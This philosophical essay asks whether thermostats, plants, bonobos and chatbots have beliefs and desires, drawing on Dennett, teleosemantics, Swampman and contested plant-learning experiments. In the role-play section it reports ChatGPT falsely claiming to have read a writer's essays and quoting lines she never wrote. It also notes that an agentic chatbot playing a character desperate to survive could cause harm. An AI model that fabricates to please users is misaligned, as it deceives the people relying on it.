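In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine on which Dennett's recipe would work perfectly, but which seems to have no mind. Programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When somebody types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. Block thought the machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies would belong to the programmers.

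No one could build Block's machine. If a conversation had only a hundred points with ten sensible ways to continue at each, its list would contain 10^100 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Dennett can say that anything real that behaves in such varied ways must have a complex inner organisation, and he did say that his test puts a "severe constraint" on what is inside a believer. But he also said that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. Block's machine is conceivable, which is enough to refute that claim.

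Dennett's view needs a small repair. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, imagines a simpler machine than Block's, a program that multiplies by looking up each product in a vast table of unknown origin. However many answers it gets right, the next entry could be wrong, because no rule connects the entries. A program that calculates can apply one short procedure to every pair of numbers. So one could require that a believer not only behave in the right way but also have machinery far more compact than a list of its responses, which would rule out Block's machine.

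Worden puts neural networks in the same class as the lookup table, because no theory of a large network is shorter than the list of its connection strengths. But nobody has a short theory of all the connections in a brain either. The repair depends on whether the machinery is smaller than the list of replies. A model with a hundred billion adjustable numbers is far too small to store 10^100 conversations, so it must produce most of its replies by some more general method, which may or may not count as understanding.

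### Whether too many things count as believers

Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, which "believe" there is danger and keep their shells shut, and to lightning, which an electrician told him "wants" to find the best way to the ground. He does not apply it to a lectern. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays where it is. But everyone already knew that it would, so attributing the belief and desire to it does not improve the prediction.

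By that standard, a thermostat doesn't seem to qualify. The description "it switches on below 18 degrees and off above 20" is as short as one that uses beliefs and desires, and it predicts just as much. Dennett replies that whether a description succeeds shouldn't depend on how clever the observer is. That is a good answer to Nozick's example of the Martians, whose calculations are enormously long, but it doesn't help with the thermostat, because anyone can use the mechanical description without extra effort.

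Bennett's proposal, that we should attribute beliefs only when doing so unifies episodes with nothing else in common, handles such cases better. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One mechanical sentence describes everything it does, so we needn't say that it wants food. But if an animal digs for food in one place, climbs for it in another and waits for it in a third, only the food connects these actions. Bennett accepts that this makes belief a matter of degree, but adds that some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". Dennett could adopt this proposal without giving up anything important, and it would remove the examples that make his view look frivolous.

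### Whether a chatbot is only playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer a rival description of chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest that a chatbot plays a character, much as an actor does, and that the beliefs and desires in its conversation are the character's. In a game of twenty questions, for example, the chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and names it at the end. But if the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never settled on one.

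Dennett's method can detect this mistake. Anyone who thinks the chatbot has secretly chosen an object will expect it to name the same one each time, and that prediction fails unless the chatbot first writes its choice in notes it can consult later. The method also applies to a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, which Stone and Stojnić discuss. ChatGPT told her that it had read "every word" of her essays, and quoted lines she had never written. Someone who assumed it was trying to please her would have predicted its behaviour much better than someone who assumed it was an honest reader.

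The role-play description is a useful warning against believing what a chatbot says about itself, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no pattern of beliefs and desires. An actor can play a chemist without knowing any chemistry because somebody else wrote the lines, but a chatbot that plays a chemist and correctly answers new questions has no script to supply the answers. Its desires are more doubtful, since a few sentences from a user can sometimes give it a different character with different aims. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot that can take actions could do as much harm while merely playing someone desperate to survive as a person who really is desperate.

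### Where the five cases fall

Even on this generous view, a hammer, like the lectern, has no beliefs or desires, because we can predict that it will stay on the bench without assuming it wants to.

The thermostat is at the very bottom of Dennett's scale, and on Bennett's amendment it drops off.

Dennett says that the intentional stance works for plants, and recommends that gardeners in places with late storms choose apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". A bean shoot that "looks for" a pole is a similar case. Since he also denies that plants have minds, he must think that something can be an intentional system without having a mind. The bean would rank above the thermostat only if it reaches supports in varied ways that no single mechanical rule covers.

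A bonobo is high on the scale because it pursues the same goal by many different means. It would be higher still if it could follow a game of pretend, since we would have to credit it with tracking what is true in the game as well as in the room. People are even higher, mainly because of language. Dennett asks how anyone could credit a creature without words with a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

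The chatbot's beliefs and wants fall at different places on the scale. Crediting it with knowledge of geography or chemistry predicts its answers well, and by Dennett's standard that is all it takes to have such beliefs. Its wants are less settled. If it is booking a journey and the first train is full, we can predict that it will look for another, so during that task it wants to get the traveller there. But if its aims change whenever someone rewrites its instructions, they form a weaker pattern than a bonobo's wish for food.

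## The view that meaning comes from function and history

Dennett looked for a thing's beliefs in the pattern of its behaviour, while other philosophers ask how it came to have its inner states. The gut bacterium's swim towards a useless sugar looked like a mistake because of what such swimming had done for its ancestors. *Teleosemantics* generalises this idea into a theory of aboutness. Roughly, a state represents a condition if the state guided behaviour that succeeded when the condition was present, and selection kept the mechanism that produces the state for that reason.

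A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers nearby dive. In the past, diving saved beavers when there was danger, so the slap means danger. If a falling branch startles the beaver, the slap still means danger, but it is a false alarm.

Functions help explain how a state can be mistaken, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart is for pumping blood even when it can't. It isn't for making a thumping noise, though healthy hearts do thump, because the noise didn't help animals with hearts leave descendants. The simplest alternative, that a state means whatever causes it, leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If causes fixed meaning, the state would mean "cat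 or crumpled paper", and it would be correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

### Dretske and Millikan

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed the best-known versions of the theory in the 1980s. For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*, and it indicates a condition only if the probability of that condition, given the state and the local circumstances, is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels began ringing the doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. Dretske held that evolution or learning recruits a state to control movement because of what it indicates. After that, if the state occurs without the condition, it is an error. The weakness is that the state can never give a false alarm while it is being recruited,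 which seems too strict a requirement for any real animal to meet.

Millikan explains what a state means through whatever uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. On her account, the state means the condition that had to hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why selection kept it. *Teleosemantics*, by Papineau, illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers the three responses protect against. A signal needn't be reliable on this account, so most of the tail slaps beavers use to warn of danger could be false alarms, as long as the true ones saved enough beavers.

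But Millikan's theory has odd results when a state's cause differs from its benefit. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see something red. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer predators this way". Yet a kimu might not recognise a predator, and it would join a crowd of them if somebody planted a red flag there.

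Millikan accepts this result. Karen Neander avoids it by arguing that selection can favour a mechanism only for responses that the mechanism is able to make. The kimu's eyes respond to red and not to the absence of predators, so on her view the state means red. Her account is more believable for perception, but it is hard to extend to other thoughts, because some are about things that cannot have caused them, such as tomorrow.

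### A bacterium and a bar magnet

In 1986 Dretske looked for a mistake in nature that didn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and thought he might have found one in certain ocean bacteria. These cells contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down into the ground, so a cell that swims north also swims down, away from oxygen-rich water that would kill it and into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the cell can follow it up into the oxygen-rich water and die.

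This looks like an error even though nothing in the cell has broken. The bacterium has its magnets because following them led its ancestors to safety, but this time following them didn't lead it to safety. A stone that rolls off a cliff makes no mistake, because its shape doesn't result from where rolling took earlier stones.

However, it isn't clear what the cell is wrong about. Its state is false if it means "less oxygen this way", but true if it means "magnetic north this way", in the sense of the field around the cell, in which case the cell is just unlucky. Selection favoured both following the field and reaching the sediment, because the cells reached the sediment by following the field. Neander describes a similar chain in antelopes. A gene changes the blood's haemoglobin, so the animal takes up more oxygen, can move to higher ground and finds richer pasture there. Every link helped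 the gene to spread, so the history doesn't pick out one of them as *the* function.

Millikan takes the content to be "less oxygen", because swimming benefits the cell only if it leads to water with less oxygen. On Neander's principle, the content is the magnetic field, because the magnets don't respond to oxygen. Dretske concluded that only a creature able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing could have states with a definite content, because no fixed list of nearer signals could then serve as an alternative content. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list of signals a creature learns to use over its life is fixed after all and could serve as that alternative.

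David Papineau instead thinks the content of such simple states really is indeterminate, and he calls it moot whether we should speak of representation at all in creatures that lack the features of beliefs and desires. This seems acceptable for bacteria but wouldn't be for people. A theory of meaning has to explain why someone who sees a chair and walks over to sit on it has a state about the chair and not about the light reaching their eyes.

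The bacteria are also less uniform than the example suggests. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes one from New England that swims south in response to high oxygen, which should take it up instead of down. Its magnets may have some other function. Claims about function are claims about the past, so biologists can't always settle them by observing what an organism does in the laboratory.

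### Whether a trained network is more like a tool or an organ

A tool gets its function from the people who make or use it. Feser (2010) recounts Dretske's point that a faulty doorbell's ring still means that someone has pressed the button, because we gave the bell the job of signalling this. An eye's function comes from what eyes did for earlier animals. Teleosemantics must appeal to functions like the eye's to explain how aboutness began, because the intentions of doorbell makers are already about something.

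Neural networks don't fit neatly into either group. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores matched those of human assessors. With different training data, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films. The final score is like the doorbell's ring in that people chose what it should measure. But nobody chose what the artificial neurons in the middle should do. When Lucie points to one whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number shows about her, the bank can't tell her. If these inner states have functions, they acquired them in training.

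People set the goal of a network's training, much as farmers chose which sheepdogs had puppies, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep doesn't get its content from the farmer. The comparison is imperfect, because dogs could see sheep before anyone bred them. A trained network lacks original intentionality by Speaks's strict standard if its developers' aims help to explain what its states are about. It might have original intentionality by the looser standard, since its states would go on guiding what it does even if nobody interpreted them.

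### How training compares with natural selection

Suppose a language model receives the words "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", and the next word in the training text is "way". The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted this word. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability, *p*, that the model gave to the right token:

*L* = −ln *p*

If the model gave "way" a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. At 0.2 it would be about 1.61. Software then works out, for each adjustable number or *weight* in the network, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This slope is ∂*L*/∂*w*, and the simplest form of the update is

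*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the slope for one weight is 2 and *η* is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.02, which by itself lowers the loss by about 0.04. The software changes all the weights together and moves on to more text.

Evolution begins with variation among organisms, which comes partly from mutations that occur at random with respect to what would be useful, whereas training usually has a single network with no rivals, and the software calculates each change. The test for organisms is surviving and reproducing, and the test for the network is predicting the text. Both processes also carry results forward, since offspring inherit the genes of the organisms that did well and each training step starts from the weights that the previous step left.

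Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard the randomness of mutations as the crucial difference, but think the difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics because both processes define a goal and a normal way of pursuing it. That seems right, because hearts would still be for pumping if mutations had been biased towards better hearts.

A more troublesome difference is that natural selection keeps a trait because of what the trait *did*, whereas an update changes a weight because of what a small change *would do* to the loss. So when a useful group of weights first appears, no past success explains it. But later updates tend to leave the group alone, because damaging it would raise the loss, and it then persists partly because of what it has been doing. Whether this counts as selection depends on whether selection requires competing copies. Justin Garson has argued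 that it doesn't, and that keeping some things and losing others is enough, as when a brain keeps some of its connections. Teleosemanticists have reason to prefer this broader notion, because without it they would struggle to explain how people's learned concepts get their content.

Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against five theories of representation, including teleosemantics, and conclude that the models have inner states that represent the world. They leave open whether the models also have beliefs and desires, because that would require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for those inconclusive. Their comparison with evolution supports the claim that a network's states can have functions, but it doesn't yet show whether those functions concern the world.

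### Whether training selects for facts or for text

In its first stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next word in a text, whether or not the text is true. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that also goes on answering "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

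Goldstein and Levinstein reply to this worry that keeping track of the world may be a good means of predicting text. For example, a model that had learned some physics would be better at continuing a physics textbook. The antelope example supports this reply, since selection can favour a means as well as the end it serves. So a model trained only on text could still have states about the world. But it might instead rely on which words tend to occur together, and knowing the training goal isn't enough to tell which method it uses.

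Researchers often point to a resemblance between a model's inner states and the world. For instance, a model's states for city names may be arranged somewhat like the cities themselves. Williams calls this a *structural correspondence*, meaning that relations among things in the world reappear among the inner states matched to them. Such matches are easy to find. Patterns in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog still wouldn't represent the asteroids.

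Williams therefore adds two requirements. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing in question. Rats seem to meet both. Certain cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal, which works only if the connections match the layout of the surroundings.

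A language model's inner states might match the world only as a by-product of matching the statistics of language, which resemble the world too. Williams proposes adjusting the states to match either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment helps more. This test is possible because the two sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Chen and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that disturbing a model's states for location made its geographical answers worse, but they didn't make the comparison with word statistics. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world, but that nobody has yet established whether they do.

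### What feedback adds

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the later training on people's ratings can connect a model's states to things outside language. Their title adapts Harnad's worry about symbols defined only by other symbols, and the worry applies equally to the lists of numbers, or *vectors*, that language models use.

Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call "grounding". A word may be tied to perception and movement, to other words, to a store of knowledge or to what two speakers have agreed on. The fifth kind, *referential* grounding, connects a state to the thing it is about, and they think the grounding problem is about this kind. A model can get it through the right causal history, which ratings help to supply. Cameras and bodies, they add, are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. This fits teleosemantics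 well, because a camera gives a system more input but does not give any of its states the function of representing the scene correctly.

Williams agrees that feedback makes a difference. When a rater marks down an answer for being false, its falsity is part of why the model changes. In the first stage of training, by contrast, a false but likely sentence gets full credit.

Yet raters can reward only what they *take* to be true. In the story about Poland, raters who had missed the news would go on rewarding "Warsaw". Developers also usually train a second network to imitate the raters, which makes the link between the model's training and the facts even less direct. Millikan's theory allows for some error, since a signal needs to be right only often enough for its accuracy to explain its success. On easy questions of geography, truth probably does explain most of the approval. On questions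 that raters can't judge, the training may simply favour answers that sound right. Developers also train models on problems that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, and in those cases the reward depends on the result instead of a rater's judgement.

So feedback can give a model states whose function is to match the facts, but probably only on some subjects. Having such states would still fall short of understanding, and Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what point referential grounding has if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would make a false statement the model's own error, not only an error for the reader.

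In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss the claim that large models develop similar inner structures because they are all approaching the structure of reality. They conclude that similarity between models can't show what any of them represents. To show that, researchers would have to identify the states that matter and explain how those states contribute to success, which is close to what Williams asks for.

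Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects to teleosemantics itself. The theory explains which content a state has once a system uses its states as guides, but Wu argues that it can't explain how anything first came to use a state in that way. A defender could point to the magnetic bacterium. We can describe the magnet turning the cell, and the cell surviving, without mentioning representation, so this kind of use doesn't presuppose it. Wu would probably reply that the cell doesn't represent anything, because a real representation must be able to fail by a standard within the system's own organisation. The bacterium can't register that it went wrong. But if representation requires that ability, many animals may not have representations either.

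### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact copy of him. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics none of his states has a function. He therefore has no beliefs or desires, not even false beliefs about where he is.

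Most people find it hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that he does by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Tercel, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander compare aboutness with water. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up wouldn't be water, whatever people called it, and Swampman's states might likewise only resemble thoughts. That is possible, but we accept the chemical account of water because chemistry explains what water does. History doesn't explain what Swampman can do now, since he can do everything Davidson could.

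Evolution supplies a less fanciful case. The first bacterium whose magnets led it down to the sediment had no ancestors that had benefited from having them. It swam as its descendants would, but on this theory the state that guided it meant nothing. That seems harmless, because we can say that the first cell was lucky and that later ones inherited a way of finding the sediment. We give up much more if we say that Swampman's states mean nothing, because he understands in the practical sense of getting new cases right. If a stranger asks him the way to the station, he will give good directions, and he can adapt them when a road is closed.

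Nicholas Shea offers a compromise in which Swampman's states have no settled content at first but acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Landau and Keren think this view suits artificial systems. It is more plausible than saying that Swampman could never think about anything, though it still implies that his first conversation has no meaning for him.

A copied chatbot has its weights because of the original's training, so it isn't a Swampman. But suppose a computer produced the same billions of numbers by chance. This accidental chatbot would answer every question as the trained one does, yet the theory would give content only to the trained one's states. Without further training, the accidental one couldn't even acquire content by Shea's route. Teleosemantics can explain the standard by which a state counts as mistaken, but the example suggests that a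 system's abilities don't depend on having such a standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that these theories aren't usually about how anyone *grasps* a meaning.

The theory also has trouble with the other mark of aboutness, that people can think of what doesn't exist. Unicorns never existed, so they can't have helped anyone's ancestors. Some teleosemanticists answer that selection fixes only the simplest contents, such as shapes and colours, and that people build the idea of a unicorn from simpler ideas like horse and horn. Nobody has explained in detail how people could build the ideas of democracy or tomorrow in the same way.

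### How the five cases differ in their history

A hammer has a function because its makers gave it one, but it has no inner states that guide what it does. A cracked hammer is therefore defective without being wrong about anything.

A thermostat has a state whose job is to match the temperature of the room. In older models, that state is the bend of a metal strip, which changes as the strip warms. Engineers and householders give the strip this job, so its errors are errors by their standard. They could give it a different job, as the drinks company in Panama did with Dennett's coin tester.

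No one designed the bean's responses. If natural selection kept its response to touch because the things that shoots touched were usually supports, then a shoot that winds around a loose string makes a mistake of its own, at least in the minimal way that the magnetic bacterium does. Papineau would consider it moot whether to call this representation.

Natural selection shaped the bonobo's perceptions over a long history, and the bonobo also learns from its own successes and failures, which would satisfy even Dretske's demand for learning. A drink that exists only in a game is harder to explain. The ape would have to combine states that got their content from real cups and real juice.

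The chatbot has a better case for meaning on this view than on Searle's, because what a thing is made of and whether it is alive don't matter. Its training can give it states with functions, and where feedback rewarded true answers, some of those states may be about Poland and not only about the word "Poland". An agent trained on whether it booked the right train would have a stronger case for having states about trains, though neither system would understand what a journey is just by having such states.

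## What experiments show about plants

Plessner denied that a plant has a centre that directs it, Thompson holds that every plant makes sense of its surroundings, and Searle treated talk of a thirsty lawn as a figure of speech. These views depend partly on what plants can do, which biologists can test.

Charles and Francis Darwin studied the slow circling of growing shoots in *The Power of Movement in Plants* (1880). According to *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026), they thought the circling had no special purpose. A shoot that circles whether or not there is a pole, and winds around whatever it bumps into, can find a pole without aiming at it. If the shoot were aiming at the pole, the pole should affect its movement before they touch, and the shoot should find another way if something blocks its path. It would be even more impressive if the shoot kept heading for the pole once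 nothing from the pole was reaching it.

Reaching a useful endpoint is not enough to make behaviour goal-directed. The biologist Ernst Mayr called behaviour goal-directed if an evolved program leads it to a useful endpoint, but Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Debunking a myth* that this definition also covers ordinary physiology. They describe amoebae that find their way through mazes to the source of an attractive chemical by breaking down the chemical ahead of them, which creates a gradient they can follow around corners.

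People who argue about plants often confuse three claims: that plants respond flexibly, that they represent absent things, and that they feel. Evidence for one may not support the others.

### Peas, a fan and a light

The best-known experiment on plant learning copies Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs, which learned to salivate at a sound that came before food. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) used blue light in place of food and the breeze from a small fan in place of the sound.

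Each pea seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew for 90 minutes, and a light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The fan and the light were always in the same arm of the pipe for some seedlings and always in opposite arms for others. The light changed sides between sessions, so only the fan reliably indicated where the light would appear. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, the experimenters gave 26 of them the fan alone and left another 19 undisturbed. They placed the fan so that a seedling that had learned the connection would grow away from the arm where it had last received light.

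All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been. Of the 13 seedlings trained with the fan and light together, 8 (62%) grew towards the fan, and of the 13 trained with them apart, 9 (69%) grew away from it. In total, 17 of the 26 trained seedlings grew as the learning hypothesis predicted.

That is very different from how the undisturbed seedlings grew, but not from an even split. If each tested seedling had been equally likely to grow either way, 17 or more would have grown in the predicted direction about one time in twelve. So the peas may have learned what the fan signalled, or the fan may just have disrupted their usual growth towards where the light had last been.

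A second experiment with 83 seedlings makes chance a less likely explanation. Gagliano and colleagues trained three groups at different points in their daily temperature cycle. Most of the tested seedlings in the group trained during its "day" again grew towards the fan, but only 47% and 20% did in the other two groups. They concluded that peas learn when light would normally be available. However, the undisturbed seedlings in those two groups also followed the last light less reliably, so the time of day may have affected the seedlings' response to light rather than their learning.

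### A failed replication

Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the training with more seedlings and stricter scoring. In the original study, the two experimenters scored the plants themselves. Markel shuffled the plants and left the room while someone otherwise uninvolved in the experiment recorded which way each had grown.

The fan made no significant difference. Markel compared 61 tested seedlings with 60 undisturbed ones when the fan and light had been together, and 42 with 40 when they had been apart. Markel's undisturbed seedlings had only a slight tendency to grow towards where the light had last been, unlike Gagliano's. Markel used another variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly.

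Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, objected that Markel's experiment was not a proper test. Pavlov's method works only if the food reliably makes the dog salivate, and Markel's light didn't reliably direct the peas' growth. They suggested that stray light from neighbouring mazes had interfered with the plants' response, since Markel used a small cabinet, while their own experiment used a dark room with the mazes about 20 centimetres apart.

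In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Markel replied that the surprising result was the perfect response in the original study. The seedlings had received an hour of light from one side after earlier sessions from the other, and seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after an hour. The light also came mostly from above, which should weaken its effect. Markel conceded that the weak response made learning harder to detect and that the closer spacing let in more background light, but argued that most of the light reaching each seedling came from its own maze.

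Gagliano's objection is fair, because you can't tell whether a dog has connected food with a bell if it ignores food. But the original result now depends on a response to light that Markel could not reproduce with very similar lamps. Until another laboratory reproduces that response, neither study is much evidence about whether peas learn.

Researchers sympathetic to plant cognition have had trouble with the method too. The Minimal Intelligence Lab, run by the philosopher Paco Calvo at the University of Murcia in Spain, tried to repeat the experiment. The lab's *A case study of learning in plants* lists eleven problems, from transplanting the seedlings to the design of the apparatus. The university says on its project page that learning can't be accepted or rejected with the present set-up because nobody can see into the opaque mazes. The lab planned a replication with seeds from the original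 team, time-lapse photography and an analysis fixed in advance. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed.

### Tomatoes and sensitive plants

Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought, separately or together. Five or ten days later, they exposed some of the plants to one of these stresses again. In three of the four genes they followed, plants that had received both stresses together responded to one stress with a change in activity that the researchers had associated with the other. They call this associative learning, but the study of 168 plants measured gene activity, not behaviour. It also had no group that received both stresses at separate times before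 the test, which would help to show whether the pairing mattered or whether two stresses left a stronger after-effect than one.

Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, studied the sensitive plant, which folds its leaves at night and when touched. They kept 18 pots in a dark tent and repeated a three-day cycle for 74 days, with twelve hours of light on each of the first two days and none on the third. After about two weeks, the plants moved more in the dark hours before a lit day than in the same hours before a dark one.

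Vishton and Bartosh shortened the day to 20 hours, and later varied its length at random, to find out whether the plants were counting lit days or keeping time. They report that the plants adjusted to the 20-hour day at once. But the difference in movement before the lights were due was not statistically significant in that phase. Chance alone would produce a difference as large about four times in ten. With random lengths, the pattern appeared only for days of 12 to 24 hours, a range they identified after seeing the results. They also measured all the pots together, so a single plant could have produced the effect. They acknowledge these limits and ask for replications that follow each plant separately.

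The daily rhythm itself is much better established. Plants kept in constant darkness go on moving their leaves in a daily cycle, so a leaf can open when no daylight is coming. On the teleosemantic view, this might count as a simple mistake about the time of day.

The clock times responses the plant already has, which is far less than thinking about an absent lamp. Using the same stored information in different ways would be better evidence that a plant represented the lamp. For example, the plant might grow towards the lamp's old position from a new starting point.

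### Whether a bean moves towards a pole

In *The dynamics of plant nutation* (2020), Raja, Silva and colleagues tested whether a pole affects a bean plant before the shoot touches the pole. They filmed 20 plants in ten pairs, with a pole 30 centimetres from one plant in each pair and no pole near the other. An overhead camera took a picture every minute until the shoot reached the pole.

Raja and colleagues then measured how predictable the movement was. Their method finds short stretches of the path that resemble each other and checks how often the next point is similar too. Lower scores mean more predictable movement. Beans with a pole scored on average 0.027 lower than beans without one, which scored roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The difference is small but statistically significant. They also found a difference in how complex the movement was, but this evidence is weaker because they tested the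 periods in which the graphs already showed a difference.

The study by Raja and colleagues gives some reason to think that beans respond to a pole from a distance. It doesn't show that beans aim at the pole, because a shoot can circle more regularly without getting closer to anything. The researchers analysed movement along only one axis of the picture and didn't identify what the beans had sensed. The beans might, for instance, have sensed a change in the light that the pole caused in the white-lined booth. It would help to know how often the shoots without a pole passed through the place where one would have stood.

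### Whether pea tendrils have intentions

Pea plants climb with tendrils, thin shoots that coil around a support. Umberto Castiello's group at the University of Padua films them in three dimensions and compares their movements with animals'. *Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants* (Bonato, Simonetti and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2019 experiment in which the group grew peas near a thin support, near a thick one or with no support. The tendrils moved faster and opened wider for the thin support than for the thick one. Thick supports are harder for climbing plants to hold, so the group suggested that the peas were slowing down to be more accurate.

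In 2024 Bonato and colleagues compared peas that climbed a wooden pole with peas that climbed another pea plant, sixteen plants in all. The tendrils approached the living support more slowly. In the last tenth of the approach, they made about 116 small adjustments on average for the living support and 170 for the pole. The group concluded that peas can classify supports and carry out "a movement plan" suited to each. It had published *Evidence of motor intentions in plants* in 2023.

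The measurements may be right, but a plant doesn't need a plan to produce them. Bonato and colleagues counted an adjustment whenever, for example, a tendril switched between moving towards the support and moving away from it. A circling tendril does this anyway, so calling each change a correction assumes that the tendril has a target. A living pea also differs from a pole in its shape, its movement and the chemicals it gives off, and any of these could slow the tendril down.

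Researchers could test for an intention by interfering with a tendril's approach to a support. If they blocked the direct path, a tendril pursuing the support should try another way round. If they removed the support halfway through, a tendril that kept steering towards the empty place might have some inner state that stood for the support's position. They would have to rule out that it was just finishing a bend it had already begun.

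### Following a trail

Mallatt and colleagues argue that in every experiment on plants, the plants have had a trail to follow, such as light, moisture or a chemical. They contrast this with an experiment on hunting spiders. From the top of a cylinder, a spider could see prey on one of two perches. It then had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two roundabout routes. The prey was sealed behind clear plastic, so the spider had no smell to follow. The spiders usually chose the right route two to four times as often as the wrong one, so they must have kept some record of where the prey was.

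This is a good test of whether an animal can represent something absent, but it is too strict a test of whether the animal has a goal. Mallatt and colleagues say that the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* finds food by following trails and searching when it loses them, and most people would still say that the worm is looking for food. Plants also haven't failed the spider's test, since Mallatt and colleagues themselves say that nobody has tried removing the trail a plant is following.

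Bennett's test for a want is easier to pass. Behaviour passes if no single mechanical rule covers all of it. A shaded plant may grow a longer stem and broader leaves, which both help it collect more light. But if the same change in the light triggers both responses, one rule covers them and we needn't say that the plant wants light. The experiments on beans and peas haven't yet shown the kind of variety Bennett had in mind.

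### Whether critics apply a double standard

Pecere describes how the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues accused other researchers of anthropomorphism, or treating plants as if they were human, for writing that plants learn and feel. Calvo and the biologist Anthony Trewavas replied, "This is surely circular reasoning." If critics assume that learning needs nerves, no experiment on a plant could change their minds. Defenders can also call this a double standard. When a sea slug changes its behaviour after two stimuli have occurred together, biologists call it learning without first asking whether the slug thinks, so they should say the same of a pea.

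That is a good reply to anyone who makes nerves part of the definition of learning. But it doesn't answer Markel, who used the same definition as Gagliano and failed to find the effect. Biologists would also doubt a claim about rats if it rested mainly on a few dozen animals and another laboratory couldn't reproduce it.

Mallatt and colleagues also criticise the evidence. They cite a review of experiments on plant learning, mostly from the 1960s, in which none of the positive results had been replicated. They also discuss a study in which researchers trained wild strawberries to associate light or shade with rich soil. Plants trained in the light later put more growth, by weight, into lit patches, as the researchers had predicted, but they didn't send more shoots there. Some other results were the opposite of what was predicted. Mallatt and colleagues object that the researchers treated these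 mixed results as a success.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Some disagreements about plants would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. When an insect bites a leaf of thale cress, a wave of calcium spreads to distant leaves and switches on their defences. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, notes that biologists largely agree on these facts but disagree about whether to call the response cognition or sophisticated physiology.

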